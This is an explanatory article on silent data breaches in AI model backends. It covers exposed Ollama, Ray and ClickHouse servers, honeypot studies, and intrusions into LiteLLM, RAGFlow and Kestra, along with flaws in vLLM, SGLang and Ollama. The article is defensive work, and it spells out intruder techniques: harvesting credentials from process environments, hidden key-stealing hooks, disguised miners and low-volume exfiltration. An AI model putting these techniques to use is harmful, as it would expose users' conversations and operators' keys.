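# Silent data breaches through backend access to AI model infrastructure

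## What an AI backend holds and what makes a breach silent

An AI backend consists of the servers that run the model, the gateways that route requests to them, the databases that keep conversations, and the storage for training data and the model itself. Users see only a chat window. A silent breach is unauthorised access to the backend that left no record, left a record nobody noticed, or was noticed but neither acted on nor disclosed.

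*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys, and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The team found break-ins at three providers. According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the earliest dated from mid-July 2026, and none of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them.

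The example deployment is an invented company that illustrates the quantities involved. Its one gateway takes 2 million requests a day. Each request involves 4 KB of text going in and 2 KB coming back, so the company handles 12 GB of text a day. It keeps conversations for 30 days, which adds up to 360 GB. A bucket (a container for files in cloud storage) holds 400 GB of fine-tuning data, the examples that adapt a general model to the company's own work. The model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB. Staff and programs read stored data 50,000 times a day. The conversations, fine-tuning data and model total 900 GB, which would fit on one portable drive.

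### One request, followed through

A request first reaches the gateway, a service between applications and models. The application presents a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a system), and the gateway checks it, chooses a model and forwards the prompt. If the model belongs to an outside provider, the gateway must present its own credential, so it stores credentials for those providers. Microsoft, whose investigators examined break-ins at three AI systems, says the common gateway program LiteLLM may hold keys to model providers, a master key, records of the "virtual keys" that the gateway issues to teams, the connection details for its database, and the policy for each customer. Normally a few platform engineers can read these, but so can any code that runs inside the gateway's process, including code planted by an attacker.

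The next component is the inference server, which loads a model and answers requests to it. It keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), along with the prompts in progress and some intermediate results. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the model works on the decrypted text. The engineers who operate these servers can usually access that memory, as can the automated accounts that install software on them.

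The server also processes many people's text at once. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) traces past privacy leaks in cloud services to bugs, misconfiguration and operator error as well as attacks, and cites a 2023 bug in ChatGPT's serving system that leaked data between users. The paper also tests its own attack on vLLM, a popular inference server, with two simulated users who send greetings at the same moment. A compromised serving program passes doctored parameters to otherwise harmless GPU routines, which undermines the separation between users.

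Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts after answering them. An intruder on the inference server can still copy each prompt as it passes through. Constantin (2026) quotes this point in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

Whether a conversation's text is kept after the reply depends on the prompt log, the stored record of what users sent to a model and what it answered. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* describes one common arrangement. By default, the gateway logs the cost, token count, key and team for each request, but not the text. An administrator can turn on text logging for everybody, then turn it off for a single key or team. This exemption applies only to the gateway's own spend log, so other logging tools connected to the gateway still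 receive the full content. The gateway keeps old entries until somebody sets a retention limit, as LiteLLM explains elsewhere. Without its 30-day limit, the example deployment would have 4,380 GB of conversations after a year.

Prompt logs are probably the store with the widest everyday access, because engineers read them to find faults, analysts to study usage, and support staff to answer complaints. The log is usually an ordinary database, and if it is exposed to the internet by mistake, as DeepSeek's was in January 2025, it can be read without a break-in. The log may also be held by a company other than the one users deal with. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that intruders at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at the note-taking service Notion. Most of the transcripts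 were unattributable, which limits the harm but also makes it harder to decide whom to warn.

Some services search a document store before they answer, so that the model can draw on a company's contracts or manuals. The store typically keeps embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage and let a program find related ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) warns that attackers can query embeddings and reconstruct sensitive attributes from them, so a database of embeddings may not be anonymous even though the numbers look like noise. Access to the store is also often broader than it looks, because the search service's account can read all of it, even where the original documents had narrower permissions.

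### From raw data to saved weights

Training data takes a longer route, and more people and systems handle it. A company gathers text from customers, suppliers, the web and sometimes its own prompt log. Cleaning jobs rewrite the text, contractors may label it, and the result goes into a training store, meaning the buckets, databases and file systems that hold training data, fine-tuning data and saved weights. A training job then reads the data, adjusts the weights and saves copies as it goes, in case of a crash. Inference servers load the final version. One copy of the example deployment's model takes up 140 GB, and there will be other copies on each server's disk, among the files left by the training job, and perhaps in the folder of a researcher who once ran a test. Data engineers, researchers and the jobs themselves can normally read most of this.

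A data store can hold more sensitive material than its label indicates. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts its information into four grades: published material, unpublished work on public models, output from private models, and highly sensitive matters such as a developer's architectures or release dates. In May 2026, a bug in a public website exposed a METR database of work on public models, which also contained some private-model output by mistake. An independent researcher found the bug and told METR, which saw no sign that anyone had taken the data.

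Least privilege limits such accidents by giving each person or program only the access its task needs. METR had applied this principle, and it helped in another incident that year. Attackers stole a key from a researcher's machine, but the researcher had no access to the two most sensitive grades, and METR's investigation found nothing compromised beyond that key.

### What an intruder can do there

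An intruder who reaches these machines can read data, copy it, alter it, or use the computing power and model access for other ends.

Copying is the hardest to see, because nothing goes missing. To copy the example deployment's model, a program reads 140 GB from a disk and sends it elsewhere. The original file is unchanged and the inference server keeps answering, so users have nothing to complain about. Even if the owner changes every password the next day, the thief still has the copy and, as MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* points out, can use it without limit and without paying the owner. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, adds that an attacker can work on a stolen model offline, where the owner has little chance of detecting the activity.

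Reading data is almost the same act as copying it. A database sends identical bytes whether someone glances at a conversation or saves it, and its records may look alike in both cases. A careful investigator therefore has to assume that an intruder kept everything they read.

Altering the software can be just as hard to notice. In one case Microsoft investigated, attackers modified RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a model, so that it sent them every provider key customers entered from then on. They also made the code they added suppress its own errors, so that the application would keep running if the theft failed.

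LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model access at their expense, usually through stolen credentials. It should be the easiest of the four to notice, since it runs up a bill. But the thieves who took METR's key used about $600,000 worth of model access in three weeks without producing a bill, because the developer had given METR that access for free.

Real intrusions combine these. At the LiteLLM gateway, attackers ran code inside the gateway's process, read the credentials there, used one to open the gateway's database, and copied model settings and virtual keys from it. They also added their own login key and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Moving from the gateway to the database is lateral movement, which means using access to one machine to reach others. MITRE notes that in an AI backend, lateral movement may reach model registries, vector databases, notebooks or training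 pipelines. Each move uses a credential that the previous machine held legitimately, and MITRE observes that legitimate credentials make intruders harder to detect.

Backend access differs from extracting data by prompting a model through its public interface, and MITRE lists the two separately. Someone with ordinary access can ask a model enough questions to infer things about its training data, or collect enough answers to train an imitation, but they get only an approximation and have to send requests to get it. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues that the serving side is comparatively easy to control, because the platform has full visibility and can limit request rates, filter content and block addresses. This seems right for attacks that arrive as requests, but none of those controls applies to someone who copies the weights straight from a storage bucket, because they send no requests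 to the model.

Backend access is not always fully separate from attacks made through an AI system. METR's attacker got the key by asking an AI agent for it, after a fault had disabled the login page in front of the agent. But the key was a working credential, and everything the attacker did after getting it was backend access.

### Three ways for a breach to stay silent

Owners often learn of a breach from somebody else. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, publishes a yearly survey of its investigations. In the 2025 cases covered by its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them 34% of the time, and the attackers told them 14% of the time. Median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. These figures cover all kinds of computer systems. They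 also leave out breaches that nobody found, so they probably overstate how often and how quickly victims detect breaches.

A longer dwell time makes a retention limit less effective. A thief who copies the example deployment's prompt log once gets 30 days of conversations, or 360 GB. A thief who keeps copying it for 122 days also gets everything written during that time, for a total of 152 days of conversations, or about 1.8 TB.

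Some breaches stay silent because no machine recorded them. Usually what's missing is an audit log, a record of who did what to which resource, and when. LiteLLM's *Deleted Keys & Teams Audit Logs* describes a limited one. When someone deletes a key, the gateway saves the time, the person responsible and the amount spent through the key. That log doesn't show whether an intruder read a file in the training store, which needs its own audit log. The right logs have to be switched on before a breach, because they can't record past activity. Mandiant warns that a company with gaps in its logs may have to assume the worst case and disclose that. In the example deployment, the worst case is at least 900 GB.

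More logging does little to expose a breach that existing logs already record. In the case of METR's stolen key, staff were used to huge volumes of model use and frequent odd errors, their dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits, and the key had no spending cap. Microsoft describes a similar problem in an attack that began with a malicious software package on a running inference server. Package installations occur thousands of times a day across large clusters of such servers, and security teams have learned to ignore them.

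At ten seconds per entry, checking one day's 50,000 reads at the example deployment would take about 139 hours, so people cannot solve this by reading the log more diligently. Preventing this kind of silence requires alerts that pick out unusual entries and a particular person who receives them.

Some breaches stay silent even though somebody noticed them, because an analyst marks an alert as minor or a company confirms an intrusion and tells nobody outside. Dismissing an alert has become more dangerous. Criminal groups often pass their access to a second group that does the real damage, and Mandiant found that the median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Better detection will not fix either problem, so the company has to decide in advance who may shut a system down, including outside working hours, who must tell customers, and how soon.

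Disclosure matters particularly in AI services because so many of them run on other companies' machines. Customers cannot see a provider's logs, so a breach the provider does not disclose is as silent to them as one nobody recorded. After the Dragos findings, some customers heard about it from OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after Moore's account, announced that the company had dropped three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers.

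## Finding backends that anyone can reach

An intruder does not need stolen credentials if a server responds to anyone who connects. A single setting often leaves AI software open in this way. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. *Silent Brothers*, a survey by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, notes that changing one setting opens Ollama to the whole internet.

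*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) attributes this to software design as well as carelessness. Many AI programs come without a password because their makers assume a trusted network and leave each operator to secure it. Ollama's instructions for sharing a server between several users even recommend the setting that opens it to other machines, so an operator who follows them and forgets the firewall makes the server public.

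### The DeepSeek database

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked what it had left open to the internet. They listed about 30 subdomains, the named parts of the company's web domain. Most held ordinary pages, such as the chat page, a status page and documentation. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443 (a port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections), but the researchers also tried others and found ports 8123 and 9000 open on two subdomains. Both subdomains led to a ClickHouse database, a kind that companies often use for logs. It had no password, and Wiz says the search took minutes.

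The database came with a web page for typing in queries, so the researchers could list its tables from a browser. One table, log_stream, had more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. These were operating logs from DeepSeek's services, meant for engineers, but they also contained users' chats in plain text, secret keys, directory structures and details of internal systems. A visitor had full control of the database and, depending on its configuration, might have been able to read other files on the server. Wiz did not test that because its researchers only listed what was there.

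DeepSeek closed the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, according to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*. Wiz published its findings on Wednesday 29 January, and Fortune (2025) covered them two days later.

The oldest entry in the database is dated 6 January, but the exposure may have begun earlier, if DeepSeek had deleted older entries, or later, if somebody opened the ports after that date. To find out who else connected, DeepSeek would need the database's record of queries or its network's record of connections. Outsiders have neither, and an intruder with full control of the database might have erased the query record. DeepSeek did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Wiz found the exposure within minutes, and other people probably could have too, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

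### Making an inventory

Wiz's search is a good way for a company to start its own inventory, since an intruder would begin the same way. The company should export its domain records and search the public logs of web certificates, which often list subdomains it has forgotten.

Domain names alone are not enough to find every backend. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 common AI programs. Over 40% of the services it found used unencrypted connections, and 39% of those had no valid domain name, only a numeric address. To find such machines, the company has to ask its cloud provider for every public address, load balancer and firewall rule in every region and account, including accounts that a team opened with a company card.

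The next step is to scan all ports on those addresses from a machine outside the company's network. The table lists the usual ports of some common backend software, though operators can change them.

| Software | Use | Usual port | What an open one may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Inference server | 11434 | Model names, free use, sometimes weights |
| vLLM | Inference server | 8000 | Model names, free use |
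| LiteLLM | Gateway | 4000 | Keys to model providers |
| Ray dashboard | Running jobs on many machines | 8265 | Control of the machines |
| Jupyter | Notebooks for writing and running code | 8888 | Files, and control of the machine |
| MLflow | Tracking experiments | 5000 | Training records and saved models |
| Qdrant | Database of embeddings | 6333 | Stored passages and embeddings |
| ClickHouse | Database, often for logs | 8123, 9000 | Prompt logs and keys |

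An open port doesn't prove that the service behind it will answer requests from anyone. A tester can check by sending each service a harmless request without a credential, such as a request for its list of models. Hou and colleagues found that Ollama servers answered more than 35% of such requests, while Open WebUI and Gradio, two programs that put a web page in front of a model, answered fewer than 0.1%.

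Test systems that nobody registered are the hardest to find. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) lists development and staging machines with public addresses among the mistakes that attackers exploit. The cloud bill is a good place to look for these machines, because those with GPUs are expensive. Each machine in the inventory needs a named owner, a purpose, a list of the data stores it can reach and a list of who should be able to connect. If nobody claims a machine, the company should cut it off from the internet but keep its disk and logs, which may be the only evidence of who used it.

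Companies can't count on a stranger to warn them about a forgotten server, because the stranger may not be able to tell whose it is. When SentinelLABS surveyed Ollama servers with the scanning company Censys, it could not identify the operator, or even the type of network, for nearly a fifth of them.

A scan from outside also misses some backends. It finds only what is switched on at the time, and SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers it found only once. Some servers reply only to requests that use the right hostname, so a scan by IP address misses them. Storage buckets sit on the cloud provider's shared addresses, so the owner has to check their permissions from inside the account. Gradio can publish a demo at a temporary link that runs through someone else's server. The scan doesn't cover suppliers' machines either. A server that only the office network can reach looks safe from outside,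 but one infected laptop on that network would let an intruder reach it.

### Ray's open job interface

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training or serving a model, across a cluster of machines. Its dashboard includes an interface for submitting jobs, and a job can be any program. When Oligo Security, an application security company, investigated attacks on Ray, this interface had no authorisation check, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

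In late 2023, researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, the open job interface, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

On 26 March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been using the interface and had compromised thousands of servers, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The oldest trace, dated 5 September 2023, was a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine that gives an attacker a command line. Oligo describes this as at least seven months of exploitation. The two dates are 203 days apart, a little under seven months, but earlier attacks may have left no trace.

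The compromised machines held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Oligo has good evidence for some thefts, because Ray's job history showed attackers copying password hashes (the scrambled form in which a machine stores passwords) and mining cryptocurrency. For most of the tokens and databases, Oligo showed only that attackers could have taken them.

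The owners could also have seen the attackers' jobs in that history by opening the dashboard. Few had a reason to look, because many vulnerability scanners ignore a flaw marked "disputed", and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not add this one until later.

Anyscale considers the open interface a feature. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users give it, and its documentation says that operators must supply security and isolation from outside the cluster. Anyscale accepted that authorisation was missing and planned to add it later, but said the work was complex and might break existing installations. Oligo calls the missing check a vulnerability and notes that ready-made installation templates, and Ray's own guide for the cluster manager Kubernetes, made the dashboard listen on every network connection. Industry experts Oligo spoke to had never heard of the job interface.

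Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its argument about the templates seems hard to rebut. A warning to isolate the cluster does little to help people whose installation guide leads them to expose it. But Anyscale is right that a password would not make Ray safe on the open internet, since anyone who obtained it could still run any code. The main consequence of the dispute for operators was that no update closed the hole, so they had to close it themselves with a firewall.

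*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign that Oligo found in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers found victims by sending out jobs that made any vulnerable Ray server contact them. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster. Infected machines downloaded new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they were operating from GitHub, a similar site. When their collection of files there disappeared on 17 November, they put up another the same day.

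To avoid notice, this group designed its mining software to take about 60% of a cluster's processors, although some clusters ran at 99%. It also gave its programs the names of ordinary system processes and sent the mining traffic over the port that encrypted websites use. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use at 0% while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied. An operator who suspects mining should compare the dashboard with readings from the GPU driver or the cloud provider.

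Lumelsky and Elbaz also write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They had confirmed only "a portion" of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that other researchers had set up.

A newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affects machines that an outside scan would not find. Developers often run Ray on a laptop, where only programs on that laptop, including its web browser, can reach the job interface. A malicious page opened in Firefox or Safari could trick the browser into treating the local Ray as part of the attacker's site, and the page could then submit jobs to it. Ray 2.52.0 fixed this. The flaw counts somewhat against Anyscale's position, because a laptop behind a firewall is close to what most people would call an isolated machine.

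### How many servers are open

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 12,000 to 175,000, largely because they measure different things. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 over 293 days, but that total includes every server that appeared even once, and it may count a server twice if its internet provider gave it a new address. Only about 23,000 servers appeared persistently, and these produced most of the activity.

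*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites another cumulative count, by Xu and colleagues, of 152,137 over 362 days, and a current count of nearly 20,000 from Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports the lowest figure, 12,269 servers open without a password in February 2026. So the number open at any one time is probably in the low tens of thousands.

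The survey by Hou and colleagues is broader but older. By 20 April 2025, it had found 320,102 public services, 155,423 of them running Ollama. That is far above the 2026 counts, and it seems unlikely that most of those servers have closed since. FOFA returns results from an index of earlier scans, so some entries may have been out of date.

Results also depend on what the scanner looks for. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, the preprint of the same survey, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted 365 servers with the page title of Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models. Seven months later, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray dashboards. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake one program for another and misses software whose signature they did not know.

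These surveys can't show whether anyone broke in, and they reveal little about what a server holds. A hobbyist's copy of a public model may look almost identical in a scan to a hospital's fine-tuned model, though only the loss of the hospital's model would be serious.

### What decoy servers record

A honeypot is a decoy server that records everyone who contacts it. It has no real users, so every visitor is exploring, attacking or doing research. Four recent studies used honeypots that imitated AI services.

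| Study | Period | Decoys | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama servers | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | Several kinds of exposed AI service | 35,000 sessions |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | One server imitating 14 services | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses |
| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | Four Ollama servers | 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses |

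A few sources can account for most of the sessions in these totals. At GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, two addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They sent requests to dozens of models with harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to learn which model would reply. GreyNoise believes that a professional group was looking for badly configured gateways that would give it free use of commercial models. An operator who finds such questions in the prompt log of a supposedly internal server has good reason to check whether the server is exposed.

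GreyNoise also recorded a campaign that tried to make servers contact an outside address. It says the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, so not everyone behind the "attack sessions" necessarily meant harm.

Cohen and Fogel, of the company Pillar Security, named their study after an operation that tested open servers to resell access to them, but the 35,000 sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. At their average of 972 sessions a day, 35,000 sessions would take about 36 days, not the 40 they give. Their data overlap with GreyNoise's because the address they link to the resale operation is one of GreyNoise's two busiest, with 30,514 sessions. Adding the two totals would therefore count some activity twice.

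Elzer and colleagues found that the traffic a decoy records depends heavily on where it is hosted. They ran two versions of their decoy, one simple and one more responsive, at two sites, a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and a university network. With the same software, the simple version recorded 156,169 interactions in the cloud and 47,134 at the university. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a study with a single decoy would miss many visitors.

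Some 79% of those visitors' interactions only asked for information, such as the software version or the list of models. A much smaller number of visitors went further, sending the decoys 3,832 requests to download a model (from just 45 addresses) and trying to read cloud credentials and install mining software. Hammouchi and Lenzini saw a similar pattern. In their study, 71% of visitors sent only one request, while three addresses sent 601 requests carrying code to steal credentials from a gateway.

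The most useful finding for defenders is probably how soon probing starts. Hammouchi and Lenzini did not advertise their server, but the first probes arrived within hours. Cohen and Fogel found that the resale operation tested servers on average two to eight hours after public scanning.

Decoys also have limits. They hold no real data, so they cannot show what an intruder would have taken. A careful attacker can recognise one by asking a question that requires reasoning, or by noticing that it answers in milliseconds when a real model would need seconds. Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted fake credentials, but nobody used them, which they attribute to the credentials never having circulated among thieves. Dragos got a different result by sending its fake secrets to real AI services. An attacker who is targeting one company and already has a working credential for it has no reason to visit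 a decoy.

These timings suggest how often a company should repeat its inventory. Suppose an engineer at the example deployment accidentally exposes a server that can read all of its stored data. If the company scans once a week, the server will stay exposed for three and a half days on average, and strangers will probably find it on the first day. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the 140 GB model in about 19 minutes and the full 900 GB in two hours. With a daily scan, the server would still be exposed for 12 hours on average. The company would be safer if its cloud account sent an alert whenever somebody created a public address or loosened a firewall rule, and if it kept the daily scan to catch whatever the alerts missed.

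## Closing the ways in through serving software and data pipelines

A firewall can't hide every part of an AI backend, because applications have to reach the gateway and customers have to reach the services built on it. If a stranger can also connect, only the software itself can keep them out. Microsoft's three investigations in 2026 involved programs exposed this way: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow document search service, and Kestra, a workflow engine that runs automated jobs in sequence. The evidence came from endpoint telemetry, a security program's record of the programs that start on a machine, the files they change and the connections they make. Investigators would have learned much less from the applications' own logs.

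### From the LiteLLM gateway to its database

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders likely entered by exploiting the exposed gateway. It says the evidence is consistent with a chain of two published flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user make the gateway run a command through a feature for testing connections to outside tools. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, weakened the login check in some configurations. Together, the flaws could let someone with no credential run commands on the gateway.

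Those commands ran inside the gateway's process, so they had the same access as the gateway. The intruders first read the process environment, a list of settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Operators often put passwords there because container software makes it easy. The intruders' code picked out entries with words such as "token" and "password" in their names and sent them to an outside server. It had three tools for sending data, in case the network blocked one.

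Next, the intruders downloaded a program, named it after the Python interpreter and started it with arguments that made it look like a system service. They checked whether they could get administrator rights without a password. They also deleted other miners' scheduled jobs and adjusted the processor for mining.

The stolen settings included the connection string for the gateway's database, a single line containing the address, username and password. A short script used it to log in and copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys, then sent the contents out in small pieces. On the database side, this would have looked like the gateway's usual account connecting from its usual machine. To keep their access, the intruders added a login key, hidden files that were hard to delete, and a program that restarted itself and regularly contacted them.

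An operator watching the machine would have seen the gateway start command shells and Python scripts, which it has no reason to do when routing requests. In the network traffic, they would have seen connections to a raw IP address and repeated lookups of unfamiliar domains. The gateway's spend log would have shown none of this, because it records requests to models and the intruders didn't need to make any. The web server's log may have contained the request that let them in, but at the example deployment it would have been one of 2 million lines that day.

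Monitoring the volume of outgoing data wouldn't have helped either. Suppose the example deployment's gateway holds 100 keys, and each takes up 200 bytes with its settings. Together they take up 20 KB, while the gateway handles 12 GB of text a day, or 600,000 times as much. Sending them out would never set off an alert for unusually large transfers, so the operator has to check where data goes as well as how much leaves.

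### A hidden hook in RAGFlow

Microsoft again has high confidence that the intruders likely came in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw they used, if any. It lists several candidates, including two that let a user run code through a text template and one that let a user overwrite files. All the relevant code runs inside the same RAGFlow process, so Microsoft could not tell from the telemetry which was used. An operator therefore has to update the whole application rather than rely on patching one named flaw.

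The first sign was that RAGFlow's server fetched a web address that an outsider had supplied. The address belonged to a service that testers use to check whether a server will make outside connections. No new program started at that point, and the intruders did not run code on the server until several days later, so an operator who had noticed the connection would have had time to act.

The intruders' scripts found the RAGFlow installation, wrote a hidden file into it and changed the start-up code so that the file loaded with the service. The file contained a hook, code that runs whenever the program calls a particular function, in this case the one that saves a customer's model settings. Each time someone entered a provider key, the hook copied the key, the provider's name and the model's name, and sent them out. RAGFlow then saved the settings as usual, and the customer's model worked.

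The operator had even less to notice here than at the LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft saw no interactive command line and no mining that would have slowed the machine. Once installed, the hook ran inside RAGFlow's own process. The application log would have correctly recorded a successful change of settings. The evidence was a changed start-up file, a new hidden file, a new login key in the container and a small outgoing request whenever somebody saved a key.

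The operator should rebuild the container from a clean copy before asking customers to change their keys. The hook captured only newly entered keys, so a customer who enters a replacement key before the rebuild gives that key to the intruders too. A restart alone may leave the hook in place.

### Kestra and its neighbours' secrets

In the Kestra case, Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders likely got in through CVE-2026-49869, a critical flaw that let anyone who could reach Kestra skip the login. As with Ray, anyone with access to the job interface could run code, because workflows can contain shell commands by design. The intruders created a workflow that opened a shell on the worker, the part of Kestra that runs jobs.

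The worker had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, the software that runs containers. Workflow engines often have this access so they can start jobs in fresh containers. But a program with this access can also retrieve the settings of other containers on the machine, including their environment variables. The intruders did this and could read cloud keys and database passwords from containers they had never entered. The applications in those containers had no record of this because nobody had contacted them.

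The intruders also installed a renamed mining program. Another workflow later downloaded a script, ran it without saving it as a file, and stored the encoded results in Kestra's key-value store, which normally holds small pieces of workflow data. Anyone who could skip the login could presumably fetch the results from there, so the server would not have to open an outside connection to send them.

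The clearest signs available to the operator were a busy processor, connections to a mining pool and a workflow that no employee had written. Kestra's run history was probably the most useful application log in the three cases, because it lists workflows. But it would have shown the intruders' workflow as one more completed job. In a company where other programs create workflows all day, staff would need a list of the expected workflows to spot the intruders' one.

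### Inference servers that run what they receive

Programs exchange data by turning objects into bytes and back again, and the second step is called deserialisation. Python programs often use a format called pickle for this. According to CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's data. The receiving program carries out those instructions as it loads the pickle, so whoever sends one can run code on the receiver's machine. Pickle is designed to work this way, and it is safe only if every sender is trustworthy.

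Inference servers use pickle heavily because large models run as several processes, often on several machines, that constantly exchange data. Developers tend to leave out authentication on these internal connections, since only the server's own processes should use them. This exposes the server if the connection point, called a socket, accepts traffic from other networks. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two such sockets in SGLang, a popular inference server, that unpickled any data they received without authenticating the sender.

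Careful configuration did not always help. vLLM let operators set a private address for one of its internal connections, but a component of the underlying PyTorch library listened on every network interface regardless of that address, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround. An operator who had followed the instructions would have found the open socket only by scanning the ports from outside.

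SGLang had more flaws of this kind. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes a scheduler socket that listened on all interfaces by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes another flaw in a backup feature. SGLang's developers had also tried to make pickle safer with a list of forbidden operations, but CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that attackers could bypass the list because it was incomplete. A list of permitted operations is safer because any operation the developers forget stays blocked.

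CERT/CC's July report also covers two SGLang functions that send a model's weights to other machines. If the operator had set no API key, a stranger could use these functions to copy the whole model without running code on the server.

Setting an API key helps, but some servers did not enforce it everywhere. *vLLM*, an entry in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, describes a flaw involving Starlette that let people use vLLM without the operator's API key from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. vuln.today's *Vllm*, a list of the program's flaws, mentions a text-processing address that did not require the key. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) records an authentication bypass in all versions of NVIDIA's Triton server before 26.03. Operators who test their servers with requests that carry no credential therefore have to try every address.

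### Servers that leak their memory

An attacker can sometimes read a server's memory without running any code on it. Ollama lets users upload a model file and reduce the precision of its numbers, which makes the model smaller. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not check the data size listed in the file, so a size that was too large made the program read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), that memory may include API keys, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) and other users' conversations. Ollama wrote the memory contents into the new model, which the attacker could then have the server upload to a machine of their choice.

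*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the company that found the flaw, explains that the attack takes no password and only three requests, each using a normal Ollama feature. The most likely traces are a model that nobody on the staff created and an upload to an unfamiliar address. Cyera also writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but GitLab contradicts this. Cyera's figure of about 300,000 exposed servers is also well above the counts in the previous section. Neither discrepancy affects the advice to update Ollama and replace any secrets that were in an exposed server's memory.

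CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-5757, for which no patch existed on 22 April. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama's developers. Version 0.17.1 may fix this flaw too, because Cyera says that release added the size check CERT/CC recommended. Neither organization confirms that it does, so a cautious operator would also block uploads from anyone who doesn't need to upload models.

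Even a small leak can help an attacker. Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is. Some versions of vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that contained a real memory address. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* says this cut an attacker's guesses from 4 billion to about eight. Combined with a separate bug in an image decoder, the leak could let an attacker run code.

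Shared caches are another source of leaks. vLLM can store processed images and intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Before version 0.31.0, a user who supplied an identifier matching another user's could receive that person's processed image, according to vuln.today. The attack required a valid account and a cache shared between customers. Both requests succeeded, so a log of them would probably show nothing wrong.

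### Which versions are fixed

The table gives the main flaws of 2025 and 2026 that could expose data or let an attacker run code.

| Software | Flaw | What it allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444, CVE-2025-47277 | Running code through internal sockets | 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-62164 | Crashing the server and possibly running code | 0.11.1, then 0.26.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | Leaking a memory address | 0.14.1 |
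| vLLM | CVE-2026-48746 | Use without the API key | 0.22.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-114054 | Receiving another user's cached data | 0.31.0 |
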